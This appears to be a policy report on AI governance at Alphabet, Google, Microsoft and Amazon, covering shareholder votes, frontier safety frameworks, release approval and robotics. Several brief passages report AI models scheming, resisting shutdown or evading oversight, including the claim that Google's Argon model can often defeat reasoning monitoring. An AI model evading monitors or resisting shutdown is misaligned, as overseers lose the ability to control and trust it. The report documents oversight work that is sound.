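The main change at Alphabet is a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors. Below it, a council of executives who report directly to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, helps set compliance strategy, and a steering committee of vice presidents, due to meet about every two months, carries it out. A programme called RegReady moves control of compliance from product units such as YouTube to a central staff and places specialists in the product teams. The funds' lawyers argued that many of Google's violations had begun as profitable product decisions that no compliance officer reviewed. Alphabet also promised to keep employees' chat messages beyond the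 usual 24 hours when litigation requires it, after a court penalised Google for letting employees choose whether to keep them.

Judge Rita Lin entered final judgment on October 22, 2025. Her court keeps jurisdiction over how Alphabet carries out the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). If Alphabet does not comply, the funds that sued can go back to the judge. The sponsor of an advisory proposal has no such remedy, even if the proposal wins a majority.

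Lin doubted that the suit had caused all of these changes. At a hearing in July 2025, she observed that Alphabet had started many of them in 2021 and 2022, probably because of government investigations (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, answered that the company had designed them with the suit in mind. He added that plaintiffs who got no credit for early reforms would tell the next company to delay its reforms until it had settled. He gave the plaintiffs full credit for the board committee, calling it "a hundred percent this lawsuit". Both sides had reasons to praise the deal, since they wanted the judge's approval and the funds' lawyers were also seeking about $80 million in fees. But they agreed that Alphabet had resisted the committee, and the funds' lawyer said the two sides had argued over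 it for a year and a half.

Shareholders had already tried to get such a committee by a vote. Their proposal, *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2023), argued that the audit committee might not be able to oversee Alphabet's work on privacy, content and AI. Alphabet created a separate committee only after the lawsuit.

### Whether the $500 million was new money

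The settlement requires Alphabet to spend $500 million on these reforms within ten years. Lin (2025), in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, pointed out that this was a total, not an addition to existing spending, and asked how much Alphabet would have spent anyway. Alphabet replied, in effect, that the figure was hard to calculate. At the hearing, Lin called this "incredible". She compared the promise to guaranteeing her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when she had been giving him $20 for years.

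Feldman then said Alphabet had spent $11 million on RegReady alone in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. These figures left out many employees who worked on compliance elsewhere in the company, and he expected the 2025 figure to be higher. The funds' lawyers later described $500 million as nearly four times Alphabet's spending on regulatory readiness over the previous three years. The three figures do total $129 million, but the $500 million commitment covers ten years. That averages $50 million a year, well below the 2024 figure.

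Feldman's better argument was that the money guaranteed a prompt start. He expected Alphabet to spend it much faster than the settlement required, as it had after an earlier settlement, when it spent nearly all of a ten-year, $310 million commitment in five years. Patrick Coughlin, for the funds, called the money secondary to the committee, though he denied that Alphabet had merely offered what it was going to spend anyway. Lin concluded that there was "not necessarily a big new commitment" to spend more, and had the transcript put on the settlement website for shareholders to see. The $500 million is therefore best understood as a minimum, which would matter mainly if Alphabet later wanted to cut its compliance staff.

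### Whether the new committee oversees AI

The board adopted Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter on the day of the final judgment. The charter makes the committee responsible for overseeing the company's principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and its compliance with the law. Neither this charter nor Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, which the board revised the same day, mentions AI. The audit committee's earlier charter listed "civil and human rights" among the risks the committee oversaw, but neither new charter does.

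An AI risk could still fall under one of the broad headings. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before they vote, the board wrote that the new committee helps oversee risks "including those related to AI, as needed". Feldman had also told Lin that most of the $500 million might be spent on AI regulation in Europe. But the charter excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly, and the board says that AI strategy is the full board's responsibility.

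The committee would probably hear about a breach of an AI statute. It is much less clear whether the committee would hear about a model that had reached a capability threshold in Google's safety framework but was legal to release. That would depend on what the directors asked for and what Google's internal model reviewers passed up.

The committee also has the same three members as the audit committee, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, and Ferguson chairs both, although Coughlin had argued for a separate committee because an audit committee worries about the accounts and has little attention left for compliance. The new committee met once in 2025, when it had existed for about ten weeks, and must meet at least four times a year. It adds a fixed agenda and its own minutes. In a future oversight suit, those minutes could protect the directors, as Boeing's did, or could show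 that they had ignored a warning. Coughlin suspected that other technology companies had avoided such committees because the minutes could be used against directors in this way.

### The five AI proposals

At an online meeting on June 5, 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals. The board opposed all ten, and none passed. Five concerned AI, including two about the energy and water that data centres use. The results below come from Alphabet's June 11 filing, as compiled in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column shows estimated support without the founders' ten-vote shares.

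| Request | Sponsor | Board's reply | Votes for (million) | Support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report each year on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Google tracks where its AI data comes from and reviews each launch | 1,511 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Commission an outside assessment of how to reduce false information | Vancity Investment Management | Existing tests, policies and reports already deal with it | 1,146 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
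| Explain how Alphabet will meet its climate goals as AI uses more energy | Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund | Environmental reports already cover this | 907 | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Put AI risks to human rights in the audit committee's charter | Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada | The full board already oversees AI | 461 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | Inspire Investing | Alphabet already publishes water data for each site | 185 | 1.5% | 4.6% |

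The church pension plan's proposal dealt most directly with corporate governance. Its sponsors objected that the October 2025 charters had dropped human rights, and named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had given a board committee responsibility for AI. The board replied that AI affects too many kinds of risk to belong to one committee, that broad charters let committees adapt, and that the full board discusses AI regularly. This approach is reasonable for overseeing strategy but weaker for catching a specific danger, because it gives no particular director the job of asking for reports. Blue Bell's lack of a food safety committee counted against its directors for much the same reason.

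*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits this proposal with getting the company to act before the vote, since Alphabet set up its new committee in October 2025 and cited it in its reply to the proposal. That credit seems misplaced, because Feldman attributed the committee entirely to the lawsuit, and the proposal was partly a complaint about the charters that came with the committee.

In the two most popular proposals, shareholders asked for information about harms that had already led to lawsuits. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, pointed to Google's record on privacy and asked what risks its use of data posed to the business and to public welfare. Vancity, a Canadian fund manager, cited a finding by the ratings company NewsGuard that Google's Gemini model repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. The board answered that an internal team had run more than 350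 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad behaviour from its models, and that Google marks AI-generated content with an invisible watermark.

None of the five proposals dealt with the catastrophic dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover, or would have changed who approves a model's release. If all five had passed and the board had chosen to act on them, Alphabet would have published three reports, commissioned an assessment and amended a charter.

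### Removing the founders' votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. On April 6, 2026, the date that determined who could vote, the 835.8 million Class B shares carried 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion votes. Larry Page held 27.4% of all votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, so the two founders could together defeat any proposal.

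Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the view of its other shareholders is a matter of estimation. On the data proposal, holders cast 1.511 billion votes for and 10.807 billion against. With abstentions, the total was 12.370 billion. Published support was therefore:

1.511 / 12.370 = 12.2%

Now assume that every Class B share voted, and voted against. Removing 8.358 billion votes from the votes against and from the total gives:

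1.511 / (12.370 − 8.358) ≈ 38%

The adjustment subtracts the same 8.358 billion votes from nearly the same total for each shareholder proposal, so it multiplies every result by about 3.08 and cannot change their order.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this assumption conservative, but for a shareholder proposal it gives the highest possible estimate of Class A support. If some Class B holders voted for the data proposal, or did not vote, support among Class A holders was below 38%. Directors and executives hold 92.2% of the Class B shares and presumably followed the board's recommendation. If every other Class B vote had gone in favour, Class A support would have been only about 21%. That is unlikely, and the true figure is probably closer to 38%.

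Even without the founders' special shares, no AI proposal would have won a majority. By contrast, the founders' votes defeated a proposal to give every share one vote. It won 31.1% as published, which becomes about 96% on the first assumption and about 80% on the second.

### Results at Amazon and Meta

Average support for AI shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The number of such proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

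The highest result of 2026 was 18.4% at Amazon, for a report on how data centres and AI would affect its climate goals. The lowest was 0.001%, also at Amazon, for an advisory council on AI that would represent workers. The lowest result is weak evidence of what investors think, because the sponsor probably raised the proposal from the floor, after most shareholders had sent in their votes. Amazon (2026) listed only four shareholder proposals in its proxy statement, while Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists five at the meeting, including the council. If there were ten AI proposals, leaving this one out would raise the 2026 average to about 8.4%.

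Proposals that came back for a second year lost much less support than the averages suggest. By Glass Lewis's count, which leaves out abstentions, support for the data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Support for Amazon's data-centre proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4%, although ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025) gives 23.2% for the earlier year, which would make the fall larger. The drop in the average between 2025 and 2026 therefore seems to come more from new, unpopular proposals than from investors changing their minds about old ones.

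Shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta voted on similar climate proposals, so the results can also be compared across companies. Amazon has no class of shares that gives its founder extra votes. At Alphabet the proposal won 7.4% of the vote, or about 23% excluding Class B shares. At Meta it won 6.9%. Founders control 60.8% of Meta's votes, and if they cast all of them against the proposal, at least 17% of the other votes were in favour. Outside support was therefore roughly a fifth at all three companies, and founder control accounts for most of the difference in the published results. By the same calculation, outside support for Meta's data proposal was at least 26%.

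Meta's shareholders also voted on a proposal to make the company publish results for each class of shares, which would have made such estimates unnecessary. It won 20.1% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, and Glass Lewis puts support among the other shareholders at nearly half.

### Why AI proposals win so little support

Published support at Alphabet and Meta looks so small because the founders have extra votes. However, the Class B calculation shows that those votes are not why the proposals failed. The founders already had them in 2024, so they also don't explain why average support fell by almost two thirds in two years.

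The quality of the proposals explains more. On the same day, Alphabet's shareholders gave the data proposal about eight times as many votes as the water proposal, so they evidently distinguished between requests. Glass Lewis thinks that investors hesitate to override a board unless a sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some worry about overloading audit committees. This fits the church pension plan's proposal, whose sponsors wanted the audit committee to take on AI only months after Alphabet had moved other risks away from it. A request to add AI to the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter might have won more votes, though no one has tested this. Sponsors' politics seem to have mattered less, since a conservative group won the most support for an AI proposal and another conservative sponsor won the least.

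General trust in boards is the weakest explanation, at least for Alphabet, because its outside shareholders overwhelmingly opposed the board on voting rights. They may also have rejected its executive pay, which won 80.8% of the vote overall. If every Class B vote was in favour, outside support was only about 41%, the lowest it could have been. Outside shareholders seem willing to defer to the board on AI in particular, perhaps because Alphabet's AI business is doing well and because none of the sponsors could point to a large loss.

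That also helps explain why the pension funds did better in court. By 2025 they could cite three antitrust cases that the company had lost and, by Coughlin's account, $8.2 billion in European fines. Nobody suing over AI safety at Alphabet could yet cite a comparable record of losses and fines.

### Proposals that never reached a vote

A company may leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot on grounds listed in a federal rule, for example that the proposal interferes with ordinary business. In earlier years, companies usually first asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to confirm that they would not object. The staff's reply was informal, but the process gave sponsors a neutral review and gave companies a reason to be careful. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most of these requests for the current season. Companies still had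 to notify the SEC, but they largely decided for themselves whether their reasons were good enough.

Glass Lewis found no rush to exclude proposals at the three companies in 2026. Alphabet filed one notice, as it had in 2025, and Meta filed none, down from two. Amazon filed seven, down from twelve. Of the twelve proposals that Amazon challenged in 2025, four went to a vote, sponsors withdrew three, and the SEC's staff agreed with the company on the other five. None of the seven it challenged in 2026 went to a vote, although the numbers are small and sponsors may have withdrawn some of the proposals.

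Amazon has left out at least one proposal about its published commitments on AI. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, an entry in the investor network's database, records a request that Amazon report whether its sales of AI and cloud technology match its Responsible AI Approach. This may have been one of the seven. The proposal would have tested a company's conduct against its own policy, which none of Alphabet's five AI proposals did.

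Shareholders who objected to the exclusions turned to the election of directors. A campaign recorded in PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* blamed Amazon's nominating and governance committee and singled out Stonesifer, a director since 1997. Amazon's shareholders elected all eleven nominees in May. The SEC staff's announcement covered only that season, so it did not settle who would judge exclusions in 2027.

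## Who decides on release: internal review at Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft each decide internally which models to release, and passing every AI proposal on Alphabet's 2026 ballot would not have changed that at Google. Both companies have published a procedure with tests, thresholds and a final approval. Microsoft's executive officers, or people they appoint, give that approval. Google assigns it to an "appropriate governance function" and does not say who that is. Neither procedure gives a veto to the testers or to anyone outside the company.

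### The levels in Google's framework

Google's current framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 17, 2026), has two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is an ability that, without safeguards, would create a heightened risk of severe harm. A tracked capability level marks a lesser danger, which Google describes as significant but not severe.

| Risk | Kind of level | What the model could do | Recommended security |
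|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Critical | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| The same weapons | Tracked | Give help that could lead to significant but not severe harm | Case by case |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
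| Faster AI research | Critical | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Case by case |

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, and indicate how well a company protects a model's weights from theft. Google's level 2+ adds measures against disloyal employees and well-resourced attackers other than states to RAND's second level. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only 2+ for such a model, because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much. Google therefore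 partly settled the trade-off between safety and commercial progress when it wrote the thresholds, before it had tested any model against them.

### One model, from testing to release

Suppose Google trains a new frontier model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Before Google first releases the model outside the company, it has to assess what the model could do without safeguards. It may skip this assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. In the assessment, evaluators set the model tasks based on realistic attacks, and give it tools and extra computing power to measure what an attacker could get out of it.

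Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, describes tests of an earlier model on hacking challenges pitched at an experienced professional. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. This crossed an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level to leave a margin for error. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and released it with safeguards.

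If the new model solves nine of the 13, Google's specialists still have to judge whether it has reached the critical level, because Google defines the level by harm in the world rather than by a score. They estimate how much cheaper the model would make a serious attack. For Gemini 3 Pro, they studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google treats the new model as having reached the level unless the specialists can rule that out.

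Engineers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, and perhaps verify users' identities. Other staff try to get around these measures. Google writes an assessment of the remaining risk for both tracked and critical levels. For a critical level, it also writes a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

The governance function reads all this and decides whether to release the model. It can consider the size of the release, how often people have misused similar models, and what competitors already offer. If another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may reason that its own release would add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applies it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

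A refusal would keep the model from the public, but Google's employees could still use it. Engineers could also continue training it if its weights were secure enough. At the AI-research and stealth levels, however, the governance function must also approve high-risk uses inside the company, such as having the model automate AI research.

Outsiders might hear nothing during this process. Google involves external experts "as needed". It "aims" to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If Google decides that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, a government relying on this policy alone might never learn that the model had reached a critical level.

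### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced a model much like the hypothetical one on September 30, 2026. In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth.

Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon instead of blocking it. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders and was taking part in the American government's voluntary pre-release access programme. Officials could therefore examine Argon earlier than the framework required. Google also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts after a dispute over the release of its Mythos models.

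The documentation is much fuller than for earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests by independent groups and a study of AI research inside Google. The study found that parts of the research process had been automated, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly. Mowshowitz counts 217 pages, against 14 for the model card, and welcomes the length. But he often could not tell what a score meant, and the card reports only that attacks by Google's testers "satisfied required launch thresholds". He thinks this kind of overall judgement works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely if those in charge only want to look careful. He considers the large laboratories' decisions reasonable so far.

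### Who gives the approval

Version 3.1 has only a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI objects that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, but otherwise considers the new version an improvement.

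Google was more specific in version 2.0, which gave examples of the bodies that would approve its response when a model crossed an alert threshold, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Those councils may well still do this work, but a reader of version 3.1 cannot tell whether the approver is a group of safety researchers or the executive in charge of the product. That difference matters a great deal when a launch date is near. Google also does not commit to bringing the decision to Alphabet's board, and the charter of the board's new risk committee does not mention AI.

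A named approver would still depend on evidence that Google's own staff prepare. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined a published DeepMind safety case arguing that a model is incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. They found new concerns serious enough to affect the safety case's scope. They also warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Others could look for faults in this case because Google published it, but Google does not promise to publish one for every model that reaches a critical level.

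Google can also change the thresholds. In 2025 it could not at first rule out that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it later concluded that the model had not. Google then redefined its levels around expected harm in the real world. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions. The change is defensible, because the framework exists to prevent harm and Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place anyway, but it shows that a model's status can depend as much on revisions to the framework as on the model itself.

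### Four versions in two years

Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google added an approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*).

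Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. It added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to Google's large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). It also added the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it, which Axios highlighted in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

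In version 3.1, Google introduced the tracked levels, raised the recommended security for misuse risks from level 2 to 2+, and merged misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) with AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) included misalignment levels only as illustrations, and no decision depended on them. Now a model that reaches the new stealth level must go through a risk assessment and an approval, which is an improvement. But because stealth is a tracked level, a model that might undermine human control does not need a safety case unless it also reaches a critical level.

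*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that v3.1 was the only version Google published without a press release. Google instead added a short note to its September 2025 announcement. Over the two years, the framework has become more detailed and in most respects more demanding, but it has become less clear who approves a release.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out on April 9 that the company had already promised more than once to publish such information, including at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where it pledged to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

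Google published a model card later that month, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Fortune. Google said it would publish one fuller report per model family. The expert worried that specialised versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, might then go without published results, though they can behave very differently from the original model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the detailed report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google still called the model a preview, although the public could already use it, so Google could decide when the report was due by choosing when to drop that label.

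In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The purpose of the commitments strongly supports the accusation, but their wording supports it less because it set no deadline for publication. Nobody has shown that Google skipped the tests. But the report came out in June, too late for people who were deciding in April whether to rely on the model, and outside researchers could not check Google's assurance in the meantime.

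Google has published its safety reports sooner since then. It published the Gemini 3 Pro report in November 2025, the month it released the model, and the Argon report within weeks of that model's first limited release. The criticism may have helped, though new laws were also pushing Google to publish sooner.

### The AI Principles after February 2025

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

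Google removed its list of banned AI uses on February 4, 2025, the same day it published version 2.0 of its safety framework. In place of the bans, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

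The old rule was easy to apply because an employee who discovered a weapons project in 2024 could point to a sentence that forbade it. Today that employee would have to argue that the oversight is not "appropriate". In a report that month, Google (2025) counted more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, but research does not replace a limit on what the company will build. No law required Google to ask shareholders or anyone else before it changed the list.

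The revision is also relevant to robots. Google now supplies AI to Boston Dynamics, which promised in 2022 not to arm its general-purpose robots. Google dropped its own general ban on weapons before that partnership began, so only Boston Dynamics' promise remains.

### How Google reviews robot models

Google's Gemini Robotics models come in two main types. A reasoning model interprets what the robot sees and plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions into movements. A robot can act directly on a model's mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually hurts someone only if a person acts on it.

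Google puts its safety measures in layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a top layer of semantic safety, the common-sense judgements needed around people, such as not putting a boiling pan where a child can reach it. The model is supposed to reason about safety before it acts, and it follows Google's ordinary rules against harmful content in conversation. The bottom layer consists of separate, conventionally engineered systems that keep the robot from colliding with things. Google also uses automated attacks to look for weaknesses in the models.

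The bottom layer depends largely on the robot's maker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends that users connect the action model to a reasoning model and to hardware-specific controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. A customer could ignore this recommendation. Google has more control when it chooses who gets a model, as it did in July 2026 when it limited *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) to selected trusted testers.

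Google measures the top layer with a set of tests called ASIMOV. The original version, from March 2025, contains images and written scenarios, some drawn from real injury reports. A model judges whether an action is safe, and its score is the share of its judgements that match people's, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) used these tests to compare "constitutions", which are plain-language rules that engineers place in a model's instructions. The researchers had software revise the rules, which raised agreement with human judges from 68.7% to 80.6% for one computer-written constitution. This removed over a third of the disagreements, a large gain for a change that needs no new hardware. About one judgement in five still differed from the human one. That figure is not an accident rate, because the benchmark deliberately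 includes many difficult cases, but the remaining errors show why Google does not rely on semantic safety alone.

Later versions of ASIMOV are closer to a robot's actual work. ASIMOV-2.0 tests judgments of how severe an injury might be and what an action would lead to. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises an impossible task and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Google calls the new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, its safest yet, with significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby (Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

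None of the seven levels in Google's safety framework covers a robot that injures someone. A robot that crushed a worker's hand, or even killed several people, would not cross a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research. The stealth level could apply if a robot's model could evade human control. ER 2 is also based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026), which may have had its own review. Google treats less extreme dangers under other policies and says it keeps looking for new areas of severe risk. But it has not published a score on ASIMOV or any other robot test at which it promises to withhold a model.

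### Microsoft's two kinds of review

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes internal rules for all the company's AI products and reviews sensitive uses. Product teams must report a project if it could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The reviewers can then set conditions or advise against the project. A robot that worked near people would qualify for this review regardless of its model's capabilities, because it might injure them.

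Microsoft has turned down business on such grounds. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that it had refused to supply facial recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft feared that the software would wrongly flag women and minorities more often. However, refusing one sale is easier than delaying a flagship model, and companies tend to publicise the refusals that reflect well on them.

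Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025 and now in force, applies to its most capable models. It covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Staff first run quick tests to see whether a model might have a dangerous ability. If it might, they examine it more closely and rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring its risk down to medium or low.

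The staff then make a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. They have to consider both whether the safeguards work and whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough. On paper this is clearer than Google's version, because it roughly identifies who is accountable and because the pause covers development. But the wording would let the executives delegate the decision to someone fairly junior.

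### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft's best-known failure of internal review came before this framework. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them.

In June 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 model in India without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

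Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

The test was small, and there is no public evidence that it seriously harmed anyone. It is still strong evidence that a product team could put the model in front of the public without asking the board, because Microsoft eventually confirmed the central fact against its own interest. The board needed some control over the launch itself, such as a technical lock that only its approval would open, but it seems not to have had one. Later approval also did little to discourage a repeat. Neither Google nor Microsoft describes such a lock in its current framework, so both still depend on product teams to bring a model to the reviewers.

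### A draft code and the insider argument

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that under this code a model must put human control ahead of its own autonomy, capability and task completion, and must let people shut it down. If it can finish a job only by bypassing a rule, it must fail the job.

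Microsoft was not yet using the code to train models when it published the draft. It plans to revise the code and use the new version to guide development from 2027. Until then, the 2025 framework and the review of sensitive uses apply. The code would not replace them, because it covers what a model should do after release, not who may release it. It could make release decisions easier by giving reviewers specific requirements to test, such as whether a model accepts a shutdown in the middle of a task.

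Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in October. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he thinks companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in its work. His opinion does not bind Microsoft or anyone else. It also suits Microsoft commercially, because the company sells software that manages employees' access and detects suspicious behaviour, and could sell the same for AI agents.

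Reviewers who approve a model before release cannot foresee every task it will get, so someone needs the power to interrupt it afterwards. Google already does something similar for Argon, with software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and alerts a response team. This works only if the software detects problems in time. Google considers reading the model's reasoning one of its most effective techniques, but Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

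## Amazon: from warehouse robots to a home humanoid

Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by July 2025, and it entered robotics mainly by buying other companies. Google and Microsoft decide for themselves which models to release, but a company buying a robot maker may need permission from a competition authority, depending on the form of the deal. European regulators examined Amazon's offer for the vacuum maker iRobot at length, and their objections ended it. In 2024 Amazon hired three founders of a robotics company and licensed its models, and no authority announced a review.

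| Company | Date | Price | What Amazon got | Public merger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva Systems | 2012 | $775 million | The whole company | No public challenge |
| iRobot | Agreed August 2022, dropped January 2024 | $1.7 billion, later $1.4 billion | Nothing | Cleared in Britain, opposed by the European Commission |
| Covariant | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Three founders, about a quarter of the staff and a licence | None announced |
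| Rivr | March 2026 | Not disclosed | The whole company | None announced |
| Fauna Robotics | March 2026 | Not disclosed | The whole company, with about 50 staff | None announced |

### Kiva and iRobot

Kiva made low, wheeled robots that carry whole shelving units to a worker, who picks out the goods. Amazon bought the company for $775 million, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon lại đặt hy vọng vào robot gia đình Astro*. Kiva had sold its robots to other retailers, including Staples and Gap, but Amazon later kept the robots for itself, so its competitors had to find another supplier or develop their own. Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of something rivals need to shut them out.

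The European Commission's objection to the iRobot deal was also about foreclosure, this time through Amazon's control of the online store where rivals sold their products. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, for $1.7 billion in August 2022, according to Silicon UK. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority cleared the deal in June 2023. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation the next month and sent Amazon formal objections on November 27. Fortune (2023) reports that the Commission warned Amazon could demote other robot vacuums on its site and promote its own with labels such as "Works With Alexa".

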